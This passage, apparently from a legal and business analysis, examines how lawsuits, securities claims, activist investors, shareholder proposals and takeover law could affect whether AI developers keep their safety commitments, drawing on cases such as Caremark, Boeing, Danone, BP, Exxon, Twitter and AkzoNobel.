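Attorneys general also have limited staff and choose their cases. The Grunin Center suggests that OpenAI received close attention partly because it was large and famous, and that smaller companies could drift from their missions without anyone noticing. Campaigners can ask an attorney general to act but can't force one to. The consumer group Public Citizen repeatedly urged California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status, as it describes in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*.

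States can also sue over what a company tells its customers. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General filed a complaint against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company under the state's law against unfair and deceptive practices. The state argues that marketing ChatGPT as safe was deceptive and dangerous. According to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants the court to order OpenAI to comply with that law, treat ChatGPT's sale in Florida as a public nuisance, and restrict the collection of children's data. PBC status is no defense here, because section 365(b) covers only the duties directors owe the company and its shareholders.

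On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking for a halt to the development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the suit relies on California's unfair business practices laws and quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

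California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff doesn't need to own shares but must have lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organization can meet this test if it diverted staff time and other resources to counter a threat to its existing mission. Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. Under that ruling, the nonprofits could plausibly sue.

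The plaintiffs will find it harder to get what they are asking for. The law allows a judge to order a company to stop a practice, but California courts can decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and a request to halt frontier AI research could easily be one. Building these models is also not illegal in itself, so the plaintiffs may have to rely on the vaguer claim that the practice is "unfair".

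The suit could still affect how companies talk about risk. If the plaintiffs can use a chief executive's warning about extinction as evidence, the company's lawyers will want fewer such warnings. A court that rejected the claim early would remove most of that worry.

### Oversight claims

Shareholders who want more safety can also bring an oversight claim, whether or not the company is a PBC. This claim accuses directors of failing to watch over the company at all. It grew out of *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), a Delaware case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over alleged kickbacks to doctors. Plaintiffs must show that the directors either made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or had one and knowingly ignored its warnings.

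For years such claims nearly always failed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular procedure for discussing it. Managers had received reports of listeria in the plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that leaving it to managers was not enough. The case later settled for $60 million.

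Shareholders led by public pension funds brought a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed the claim to proceed. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to appoint a director with safety experience and to create an ombudsman program for employees who raised concerns.

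An AI developer's board could be exposed in the same way if it received no regular reports on dangerous capabilities. Because such a suit would not enforce the balancing duty, the section 367 threshold should not apply, and a shareholder with even a small holding might be able to sue. Oversight failures also count as bad faith, so the usual charter provision that shields directors from damages for carelessness would not protect them.

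Delaware courts have mostly applied the claim to breaches of the law, and have refused to punish directors for misjudging ordinary business risk. Blue Bell was subject to food safety rules and Boeing to aviation regulation. These limits matter for safety commitments because AI developers have had fewer binding rules, although California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest ones to publish a safety framework. More such laws would make it easier to argue that a board failed to oversee compliance.

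A board can also satisfy the oversight duty and still release the model. If its members receive a monthly safety report, question the researchers and decide that the risk is acceptable, they have done what *Caremark* requires. Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors faced claims because they had apparently not asked about safety. In both cases shareholders sued after people had died, too late to prevent the harm, though the settlements may have made other boards more attentive.

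### Securities suits over safety statements

Investors can also sue when a company misleads them about safety. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal antifraud rule, they must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They do not have to show that the company had a legal duty to make its product safer.

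These suits have produced large payments after industrial disasters. Massey Energy, a coal company, had told investors it had a good safety record before an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in 2010. Shareholders argued that this claim was false. A federal judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

Regulators can bring similar cases. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the company already knew of a safety problem with the plane's flight control software. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

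Courts treat vague statements more leniently than specific ones. A company that merely calls safety its top priority will usually win a lawsuit over that statement, because judges consider such language too general for investors to rely on. A developer's claim that it tests every model for a particular danger before release can be checked. If the developer skipped the tests and its shares fell when this became known, investors would have a much better case.

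Tesla shareholders brought such a suit in federal court in Texas in August 2025, claiming that the company had hidden how dangerous its self-driving technology was. The stock had fallen after Tesla's first public robotaxi trial, in Austin, where videos showed cars speeding and driving in the wrong lane. Anthropic and OpenAI were privately held for most of 2025 and 2026, so they had no public shareholders to bring a class action of this kind.

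Anthropic now has public shareholders, and it faces a stricter rule for the documents it used to sell its stock. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They could sue on this basis if the filing had misdescribed a safety procedure. The filing's long list of warnings would make it harder to argue that the company had hidden AI's general dangers.

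Such a suit would give Anthropic a reason to describe its safety work accurately, but it would not make the company keep a commitment it had openly withdrawn. The easiest way to reduce the legal risk is to promise less. A developer could replace "we will delay a model that fails this test" with "we take test results into account", and investors would have much less to sue over.

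## Step 3: What activist campaigns did to companies with a mission

An activist fund can change a company without accusing its directors of breaching any duty. At Danone, Etsy and BP, funds with small stakes pressed for new leaders or a new strategy, and each company changed course without a contested shareholder vote. All three had disappointed investors before the funds arrived, so it is hard to tell how much their missions mattered.

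### Danone

Danone, the French food company behind Activia yogurt and Evian water, had the strongest formal protection. In June 2020 it became the first listed company to adopt the French status of *entreprise à mission* (mission company), which means that its articles of association include social and environmental goals and a separate committee monitors its progress. About 99% of shareholders approved, but the American fund manager Artisan Partners did not, according to a New York Times article quoted in Econlib's *Danone and the future of shareholder capitalism*.

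In January 2021 Bluebell Capital Partners, a London hedge fund, began to criticize Danone's share price performance, which had been much worse than Nestlé's and Unilever's. Bluebell's stake was below the 5% disclosure threshold, according to the business school IMD. Artisan, the third-largest shareholder with around 3%, was also pressing for change. The Conversation's *Danone's CEO has been ousted for being progressive* put their combined holding at less than 6%. The two investors wanted a new chief executive, an independent chairman and the sale of businesses outside Danone's core.

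In early March, Emmanuel Faber, Danone's chairman and chief executive, offered to step down as chief executive but stay on as chairman. Artisan objected that a new chief executive would then lack the freedom to set a new direction, Just Food reported. Less than two weeks later, the board removed Faber from both posts. Afanasieva's *Danone CEO exit gives France governance upgrade* pointed out that the funds had not needed a shareholder vote. The new chairman, Gilles Schnepp, was the director the funds had publicly backed.

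There is good evidence that Faber lost his job because of poor results. The pandemic had hit Danone's sales to restaurants, and the funds blamed him for a weak operating record and questionable investments. IMD reports that Bluebell did not object to his sustainability agenda in itself. But Bluebell complained that he had failed to balance sustainability against shareholder value, and The Conversation argues that his progressive stance led to his removal. Econlib suggests that journalists portrayed his critics as opponents of social responsibility because Faber was so well known for it. Poor results are the better explanation, since nearly all the shareholders had approved the mission nine months earlier, though his public commitment to it gave critics something to blame.

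Danone kept its status as a mission company after Faber left, but the committee that monitored the mission had no power over who ran the company. An AI developer's board could likewise keep a safety mission in the charter while replacing a chief executive who was willing to delay a model for safety reasons.

### Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had been a certified B Corp since 2012 and was one of the first B Corps to list its shares, in April 2015, according to Quartz's *Etsy made mistakes from which other B Corps can learn*. It had only this certificate, which did not change what its directors owed shareholders.

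In March 2017 the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital wrote to Etsy's board about poor execution and governance. The shares were then 37% below their $16 offering price, according to Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018). On May 2 the fund, which owned about 2% of Etsy, publicly urged the company to explore a sale and to split the roles of chairman and chief executive. Fortune's *Etsy Might Sell Itself If a Hedge Fund Has Its Way* (2017) reported that the fund complained of slowing sales growth and rising costs.

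That same day Etsy announced a quarterly loss of $421,000, compared with a profit of $1.2 million a year earlier, and said that Chad Dickerson would step down from both jobs. A director, Josh Silverman, became chief executive. Two weeks later the investment firms TPG and Dragoneer disclosed stakes of 4.3% and 3.7% and offered to discuss Etsy's strategic options with the board. Etsy stayed independent, but it dismissed more than a fifth of its staff within two months. Its shares rose from around $11 in May 2017 to more than $200 in 2021, helped by the pandemic boom in online shopping.

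B Lab required certified companies incorporated in Delaware to become benefit corporations, and Etsy's deadline was December 2017. Silverman gave up the certification instead. In a statement published in EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*, he called conversion "complicated" and untested for companies that were already public. He added that Etsy had said this publicly over the previous year, so the decision may have been partly made before the campaign.

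Black-and-White's public demands concerned growth, costs and governance, and Etsy's poor results were enough to explain them. The mission still suffered, because managers were under pressure to cut costs and had no legal duty to protect it. Etsy kept some of its mission, though. In 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its sellers' shipping, which it could easily afford because it was profitable.

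### BP

BP's board could change the company's climate plan at any time. In 2020, under chief executive Bernard Looney, the British oil company promised to cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030 and invest heavily in renewable energy. In 2023, it reduced the target to 25%, according to Quartz. Looney's successor, Murray Auchincloss, scaled back the plan further, and in 2024 BP said it would sharply cut its investment in renewables, Fortune (2025) reported.

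In February 2025, news broke that Elliott, the busiest activist fund of that year, had built a stake of about 5% in BP. City AM's *BP ramps up fossil fuel spending and rows back on green targets* valued the stake at £3.8 billion. About two weeks later, Auchincloss abandoned the production target and a plan to develop 50 gigawatts of renewable power. BP raised annual oil and gas spending to $10 billion. It cut planned spending on renewables by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, according to Hart Energy's *BP cuts renewable investment boosts oil and gas strategy shift*.

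Elliott wanted further changes, and in March it met other large BP shareholders to discuss cost cuts and possible leadership changes, according to McFarlane and Nasralla in *Activist Elliott meets BP investors to discuss more changes, sources say*. That spring BP announced that its head of strategy and sustainability would leave and nobody would replace her.

BP's returns were poor. Its net profit fell 97% in 2024, to $381 million, and its shares had lost 14% over two years in which Shell's gained 10%. But investors partly blamed the climate plan for this, so the mission and the returns can't be fully separated here. Follow This, a group of shareholders who campaign on climate, blames BP's lack of commitment. Its founder argues in *BP lacks strategic clarity due to a discrepancy between words and actions* that BP's half-hearted investments never produced new clean energy businesses, while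 its traditional operations also underperformed.

Elliott probably made BP's retreat faster and larger, though the retreat had begun two years earlier. An AI developer could be in BP's position if it held back a model and its shares then fell behind a rival's. Investors could blame the delay even if the company had also made bad products or overpaid for computing power.

### Would PBC status have helped?

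None of the three companies was a PBC, and no well-known activist campaign against a listed PBC had centered on its public benefit by late 2026. The lack of such campaigns is only weak evidence that PBC status deters activists, because few PBCs are listed and most of those have been public for only a few years.

The legal form would do little to stop a campaign, because shareholders still elect the directors and may choose candidates who promise to balance profit and purpose differently. The existing directors could also lawfully give in, probably in a private settlement, since activist campaigns rarely reach a vote.

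### What research says about activists' targets

Three campaigns are too few to show whether activists seek out companies with a mission. *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms* (DesJardine, Marti and Durand, 2021) compared American companies' records on social responsibility with the campaigns they later faced. Companies that signaled more social responsibility were more likely to become targets, even after the researchers accounted for financial performance. They argue that hedge funds take such signals to mean that managers are spending shareholders' money on other people, and that a new strategy could therefore raise profits.

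This is a correlation, and such companies may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. Still, it suggests that advertising costly safety commitments could attract activists to a developer, particularly if its shares are doing badly.

DesJardine and Durand (2020) compared more than 1,300 American companies that activist hedge funds had targeted between 2000 and 2016 with similar companies that had not faced a campaign. After a campaign, the targets' market value and profitability rose at first, but the gains faded. Over the following years, their operating cash flow, investment and social performance declined relative to the other companies.

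Other researchers have found better results for shareholders. Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2008) studied activist campaigns against 882 American companies between 2001 and 2006. The targets' shares rose about 7% more than the market around the time a campaign became public and did not fall back over the next year. Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015) followed about 2,000 campaigns that began between 1994 and 2007 and found no decline in operating performance over the next five years.

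Studies disagree partly because of the comparisons they choose. Funds pick companies that are already struggling, and some of those would have recovered anyway. The results also depend on company size. When deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2019) weighted companies by their value, they found no significant long-term gain for shareholders. The smallest fifth of targets, worth $22 million on average, accounted for the gains in the unweighted results. A fund that targeted a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could not count on similar gains.

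Even the favorable studies measured value for shareholders. Suppose an activist persuades a developer to cut its safety testing from three months to two weeks. If the shares rise and nothing goes wrong for five years, such a study would count the campaign as a success, even though the company exposed the public to more risk the whole time.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

Activists can also push a company toward caution. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, launched a campaign against the oil company. It nominated four candidates for the 12-member board and argued that Exxon was unprepared for a decline in fossil fuel demand.

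The campaign's argument against Exxon was largely financial. The company had lost $22 billion in 2020, and the campaign criticized it for spending heavily on projects with poor returns and for having too little outside energy experience on its board. Large pension funds backed the campaign, and the index fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each supported some of its candidates. Three of the four candidates won board seats in May 2021.

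In early 2022 Exxon announced a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal left out the much larger emissions from customers burning its oil and gas. In 2023 the company agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion. The following January it sued Follow This and another investor, Arjuna Capital, to prevent a shareholder vote on their proposal for faster emissions cuts, and the two investors withdrew it. Engine No. 1 had replaced a quarter of the board, but Exxon continued to expand its oil production.

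The campaign is still the best evidence that a tiny shareholder can win board seats over a long-term risk. Activists running a similar campaign at an AI developer might argue that weak testing exposes shareholders to lawsuits, bans and lost customers. Index funds might have another reason to support it, because an AI disaster could damage their other holdings. In the Meta case, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors owe no duty to protect those other holdings, but shareholders are free to consider those holdings when they vote.

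### Votes on AI proposals

Most shareholders who want more caution can't afford a contest for board seats, so they put proposals on the ballot instead. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Support for environmental and social proposals has also fallen across the market, so the trend isn't specific to AI.

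Official totals understate support among outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta, whose founders control most of the votes. Neither company publishes separate totals for outsiders, but two analyses estimate them for 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), by a company that sells data from regulatory filings, excludes the votes of all ten-vote shares, on the assumption that they sided with the board. The blog post *Meta AGM Results* does the same with Mark Zuckerberg's shares. For Amazon, *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals*, by ICCR, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, gives results without the founders' shares.

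| Company and proposal | Official vote, 2025 | Official vote, 2026 | Outside investors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on data used for AI | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% (2026) |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | – | 9.3% | 28.6% (2026) |
| Alphabet: make the audit committee oversee AI | – | 3.7% | 11.5% (2026) |
| Meta: report on data used for AI | 9.9% | 10.2% | 32.9% (2026) |
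| Meta: data protection and AI chatbots | – | 6.6% | 21.3% (2026) |
| Amazon: report on data used for AI | 10.8% | – | – |
| Amazon: review of board oversight of AI and human rights | 10.3% | – | 11.8% (2025) |
| Amazon: climate effects of AI and data centers | 19.9% | 18.4% | 23.2% (2025) |
| Microsoft: report on data used for AI | 13.4% | – | – |
| Microsoft: report on human rights checks | 26.3% | Due December 8 | – |

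A dash means no comparable figure is available. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its official totals are already close to the outside vote.

None of these proposals would have passed even if only outsiders had voted. Support for the data proposal was much lower at Microsoft and Amazon than among outside investors at Alphabet and Meta. An estimated 95.9% of Alphabet's outside votes also backed a separate proposal to give every share one vote. Some outside investors at Alphabet and Meta may therefore have been protesting against founder control as well as worrying about AI.

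Proposals about how customers use the technology received the highest vote totals. In December 2025, after protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's products, 27.5% of the company's shareholders supported a report on its data operations in countries with poor human rights records. A related proposal on human rights checks is on the ballot again in 2026. In *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which supports the proposal, told investors that 56% of outside investors at Palantir, a data analysis company with large military contracts, had voted for a human rights assessment there.

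These proposals mostly asked for reports or changes to board oversight. None would have made a developer delay or withhold a model. Such proposals are usually nonbinding, so a board can lawfully ignore one that passes. Glass Lewis concluded that investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution.

Proposals can still have some influence before a vote. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. The timing doesn't prove that shareholders caused the change.

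### The rules on proposals

Even this limited tool may soon be harder to use. Since 1942 a federal rule, now called Rule 14a-8, has required listed companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their voting materials. A company that wanted to leave out a proposal could ask Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff to confirm that they would not object.

In early 2025 the SEC staff issued guidance on when a company could exclude a shareholder proposal because it concerned ordinary business or mattered too little to the company. Companies then made many more requests to exclude proposals, according to DLA Piper's *SEC signals potentially significant changes to Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposal process* (2025). In November 2025 the staff stopped answering most requests, which left companies to decide for themselves and risk a lawsuit. In August 2026 the staff stopped answering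 altogether, as Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains.

Amazon's ballots suggest that the change mattered. In 2025 the company tried to exclude 12 proposals. The SEC staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Alphabet gave notice of one exclusion that year and Meta of none, so not all companies took advantage of the change.

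On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and that state law and each company's own documents should decide which proposals appear. As You Sow (2026), a group that files many such proposals, said this would end federal enforcement of shareholders' right to raise concerns about corporate risk. The SEC must consider public comments before adopting the change, and *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Reviews* (2026), by the law firm Haynes Boone, predicts lawsuits.

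Companies could still choose to accept shareholder proposals, and Microsoft has agreed to do so through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). At a company that refused, a small shareholder who wanted a report on dangerous AI capabilities might have to pay to contact other investors directly. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases could still nominate its own directors, because separate rules govern board elections.

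## Step 4: What happens when a buyer offers a high price

A buyer with enough money can skip the activist's campaign and offer to buy the whole company. In 2022 Twitter's directors agreed to sell to Elon Musk less than two weeks after he made an offer. The Dutch paint maker AkzoNobel turned down three bids in 2017 and stayed independent. Different laws governed the two boards, but Twitter's directors probably had more freedom to refuse than they used.

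### When an ordinary board may refuse

Delaware's courts check takeover defenses closely because directors who fight off a buyer may be protecting their own jobs. The test that Craigslist's pill failed comes from *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co.* (1985). T. Boone Pickens, an investor whose company Mesa owned about 13% of the oil company Unocal, offered $54 a share in cash for enough stock to reach a majority. The remaining shareholders would get risky bonds, so everyone had a reason to sell early, even at a poor price. Unocal responded by offering every shareholder except Mesa debt worth $72 for each share.

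The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this defense as a proportionate response to a threat. A low price, doubtful financing, or harm to employees and customers can count as threats. Later rulings added that a defense may not make it impossible for a bid to succeed or force shareholders into the board's preferred deal.

Directors have a stricter duty once they decide to sell control. In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986), the cosmetics company's board tried to block a takeover by the financier Ronald Perelman by agreeing to sell to the investment firm Forstmann Little, which planned to break Revlon up. Forstmann offered $57.25 a share and promised to support the value of Revlon's notes, whose holders were threatening to sue the directors. Perelman offered $58. The court held that once a breakup was inevitable, the directors had to get shareholders the best price and could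 not favor a bidder for treating noteholders better.

An offer alone doesn't trigger this duty. When Paramount offered $200 a share for Time in 1989, Time's board kept to its plan to combine with Warner Communications, and the Delaware Supreme Court let it. Petrucci and Subramanian (2024) point out in *Stakeholder Amnesia in M&A Deals* that the court gave great weight to the board's wish to protect the culture of *Time* magazine. They read *Revlon* as a narrow exception to a board's general freedom to reject an offer.

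*Air Products & Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.* (2011) shows how long a board can hold out. Air Products pursued Airgas, another industrial gas company, for a year and raised its offer from $60 to $70 a share, all in cash and with the financing in place. It also won three seats on Airgas's staggered board, but the new directors came to agree that the price was too low. The board thought the company was worth at least $78 a share and kept its poison pill. The judge believed the pill had served its purpose, since shareholders had all the information they needed to decide for themselves, but he ruled that precedent allowed the board to keep it. Air Products gave up, and in 2016 another buyer bought Airgas for $143 a share.

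Airgas's directors argued that shareholders would do better by waiting. The board of an ordinary AI developer could make the same argument for holding back a model, if it honestly believed that caution would pay off. The board would struggle to defend that position if the bid exceeded any value its advisers could defend. Shareholders can also still vote out directors who keep a poison pill in place.

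### What changes at a public benefit corporation

In a case about the student lender MPower, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that PBC directors do not have the *Revlon* duty to get the best price. This gives them more room to refuse a bid or choose between bidders. The court did not decide whether they still face the closer review that courts apply when control of a company changes hands. If they do, a judge might check whether they balanced the three interests reasonably.

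Suppose two companies bid for a developer that tests every model for three months before release. One offers $100 a share and plans to cut the tests to two weeks. The other offers $92 and agrees in writing to keep them at three months. If the developer is an ordinary company that has decided to sell for cash, its directors must accept the $100, provided both buyers can pay. If it is a PBC, its directors may accept the $92 after weighing the loss to shareholders against the benefit to the public. They may also accept the $100, and a shareholder who sued over that choice would probably lose. Shareholders normally vote on a merger, so they could reject the $92 offer and then replace the board.

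Shareholders who oppose a merger can often ask a court to set a fair value for their stock, and PBC shareholders generally have this right too. But *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute* (Alexander, Hamermesh and colleagues, 2014) notes that it is unclear what "fair value" means at a company that pursues a public purpose alongside profit. If a court valued the developer as though it would never give up revenue for safety, the buyer that promised to keep the tests might owe those shareholders more than $92.

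The MPower ruling concerned the emergency rescue of a private company, not a bid for a listed one. Ortutay lists the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva among the few listed PBCs, all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. No well-known hostile bid for a listed PBC has tested the rules, and there is no good record of what buyers do with a PBC's stated benefit.

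MPower shows how completely control of a PBC can change hands. Its two lenders gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto mergers, changes to the company's governing documents, and the hiring and firing of managers.

A complete buyout would remove even the weak enforcement that PBC law provides, because the buyer would be the only shareholder left who could sue. Directors who want the mission to outlast the sale have to negotiate binding terms before they sign, and give someone other than the buyer the right to enforce them.

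### Twitter

Musk began buying Twitter shares in January 2022 and soon held 9.2% of the company. In April he offered $54.20 a share, 38% above the price before news of the bid. The board adopted a poison pill the next day. *Twitter adopts 'poison pill' defense to ward off hostile bid* (Frier, 2022) reported that the pill would last a year and take effect if anyone acquired 15% of the stock without the board's approval. The directors doubted at first that Musk could pay. They negotiated once he had arranged the financing, and signed an agreement on April 25.

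Technology shares then fell, and Musk tried to back out. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, relying on a clause its leaders had negotiated for that purpose. He gave in shortly before the trial and paid the full price in October.

Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023), in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus*, examined who benefited from the board's bargaining. Shareholders other than Musk received a premium of about $10.3 billion. Four top executives gained $215 million, including $141 million in severance and stock awards, and the outside directors gained about $93 million. The agreement gave nothing extra to employees who might lose their jobs. It promised remaining employees the same base pay for a year but barred them from enforcing that promise.

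Twitter's leaders didn't ask Musk to keep any of the company's policies on hateful posts or election misinformation, although he had openly criticized its approach to moderation. Within four months of the sale, Twitter had cut its staff from about 7,500 to 1,800. It dropped its policy against COVID-19 misinformation and let nearly all banned users return. Petrucci and Subramanian add that the layoffs included the whole human rights team and most of the staff who worked on ethical AI.

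Bebchuk and colleagues argue that Twitter's directors did not have to accept Musk's offer, though the law professor Stavros Gadinis holds that they did. Until the directors signed, they could have kept the poison pill on the grounds that the price was too low or that Musk threatened the company's culture. The Time and Airgas rulings support Bebchuk and colleagues, but it would have been awkward for the board to call the price too low when its own advisers valued Twitter at less than Musk was offering.

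The directors could at least have tried to bargain. Paying $50,000 to each of the 3,700 people Musk first laid off would have cost $185 million, or 1.8% of the other shareholders' premium. Shareholders approved the sale with 98.6% in favor, so they would probably have accepted a slightly worse deal.

Other commentators thought the criticism went too far. A response on JD Supra called the outcome unsurprising, because Delaware law limits how far directors may consider anyone but shareholders. Experts interviewed in *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale 'overstated'* (Hinks, 2023) similarly argued that other interests will come second as long as the law puts shareholders first. PBC status would have removed that excuse, but it would not have made Twitter's directors ask for anything on others' behalf, and they would still have stood to gain just as much personally.

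### Ben & Jerry's

Campaigners for new kinds of company often cite the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000 for $326 million. *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2012) describes the popular account of the sale, in which the law forced the directors to accept a generous bid against the wishes of the founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield. If that were true, a company with a mission would need a legal form that let it refuse such a bid.

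Page and Katz (2010) argue in *Freezing Out Ben & Jerry* that the law did not compel the sale of Ben & Jerry's. The company had several defenses that its board chose not to test. The founders and a close ally held nearly half the votes through shares with extra voting rights. The company also had a staggered board and poison pills, and its charitable foundation had a separate vote on certain mergers. Vermont, where the company was incorporated, had changed its law in 1998 to let directors weigh the interests of employees and communities when considering a bid.

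A lawyer replied on TriplePundit that Page and Katz gave too little weight to the directors' position. The shares had traded in the low $20s before the board said it would have to consider outside offers, and both Unilever and its competitor Dreyer's would clearly pay far more. Unilever eventually paid $43.60. Directors who refused roughly twice the market price could expect a lawsuit, and they would have had to rely on a two-year-old law.

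Page and Katz have the better legal argument, but the reply explains why cautious directors might not have wanted to rely on it. An AI developer's board would face the same choice under a PBC statute that courts have barely interpreted. The Ben & Jerry's board did at least get Unilever to agree to an independent board that would look after the social mission, which Twitter's board never asked for. Unilever and the independent board later fought over that mission. Page and Katz also suggest that a sale can help a mission, because a larger owner may be able to do more good than a small company.

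### What directors usually bargain for

Vermont's law is a constituency statute, a type of law that more than 30 states have adopted. Like the PBC form, these statutes permit directors to consider interests other than shareholders', so their record is useful evidence of what directors do with that permission.

Bebchuk, Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita studied more than 100 companies covered by such laws that agreed to sell to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019. They report in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2022) that directors and executives obtained gains for shareholders and themselves, but generally negotiated no protection for anyone else. A small minority of the agreements included terms for workers or other groups, and most of those terms had no practical effect. A second study, of more than 120 listed companies acquired in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, reached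 a similar conclusion.

The authors' 2020 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance acknowledges that contracts already protected some workers and suppliers. An employee already entitled to six months' severance, for example, doesn't need the board to negotiate it. The summary responds that states passed these laws because such contracts were not enough.

A larger gap in the first study is that it covers only companies that agreed to a sale, so it can't show how often directors turned a buyer away to protect workers or a town. It is much better evidence about what happens once a board has decided to sell, and those results give little reason to expect directors to protect a mission unless they are required to.

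Petrucci and Subramanian found much the same thing in merger agreements generally. The agreements almost never include promises about how the buyer will treat the environment or customers' data after the sale, and employees usually can't enforce the promises made to them. But Petrucci and Subramanian think boards could demand more, since a poison pill gives directors bargaining power. Bebchuk and colleagues consider that hope illusory and would rely on regulation, because the people negotiating the sale gain so little by helping anyone else. This is a good argument for an AI developer to put the terms of any sale in its charter, or give an outside guardian a veto, well before a buyer arrives.

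### AkzoNobel

The directors of AkzoNobel, which makes Dulux paint, refused three offers from the American company PPG Industries in the spring of 2017. The last was worth €26.9 billion, according to City A.M.'s *AkzoNobel triumphs over activist investor Elliott Advisors in Dutch legal battle*. At €96.75 a share, it was 50% above Akzo's share price before news of PPG's approach. Akzo called the bid too low and said it lacked firm commitments to employees and the environment, as Fortune's *Activist Investor Elliott Heads to Court to Oust Akzo Chairman* (2017) reported.

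Elliott, the hedge fund that later pressed BP, was among Akzo's five largest shareholders and wanted the company to negotiate. Elliott asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that hears company disputes, to order a shareholder meeting on removing the chairman, Antony Burgmans. Investors with about 18% of the shares supported the case.

The court rejected the shareholders' request on May 29. It found that Akzo had fully analyzed the offer and had not breached its duty to shareholders, though it advised the company to "normalise" relations with them, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Dutch court dismisses AkzoNobel case*. Analysts quoted in ICIS's *Dutch court rejects AkzoNobel's shareholder request to remove chairman* (2017) said the court saw the effort to remove Burgmans as an attempt to change Akzo's strategy, which shareholders had no right to do. Dutch directors must serve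 the company and everyone with a stake in it, so Akzo's board had a stronger legal position than a Delaware board would have had.

PPG could still have gone directly to the shareholders, but Akzo had another defense. Since 1926, a foundation had held 48 priority shares that gave it power over who could join the board. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2017), this made it practically impossible for a buyer to replace Akzo's supervisory board with friendlier directors. PPG would have risked paying for a company it couldn't run. PPG dropped the bid on June 1, after the Dutch regulator refused to give it more time.

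This foundation did little to protect the company's mission, because only members of Akzo's own supervisory board could govern it and it protected whatever they had decided. If they had wanted to sell to PPG and disregard the environment, nobody independent at the foundation could have objected. A trust or foundation run by outsiders could use the same kind of shares to oppose the directors as well as to support them.

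Shareholders also gained from the failed bid. To win them over, Akzo had promised extra dividends and said it would sell or float its chemicals division, which earned about a third of its profits. Elliott went back to court that summer, but Willams (2017) reported that the judges found its new request premature because Akzo had already called a shareholder meeting for September. Akzo sold the division the following year for €10.1 billion. An AI developer that turned down a high offer to keep its safety tests might have to make similar promises, and it would then have to find the money or faster growth to fulfill them.

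### Staggered boards

American companies rarely have priority shares, but a staggered board can also delay a buyer. Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian (2002) studied hostile bids for American companies between 1996 and 2000 and found that a staggered board the bidder couldn't get around raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%. No bidder in the sample beat such a board by winning elections. Most buyers can't hold on to their financing and keep their shareholders patient for the year or more that two elections take.

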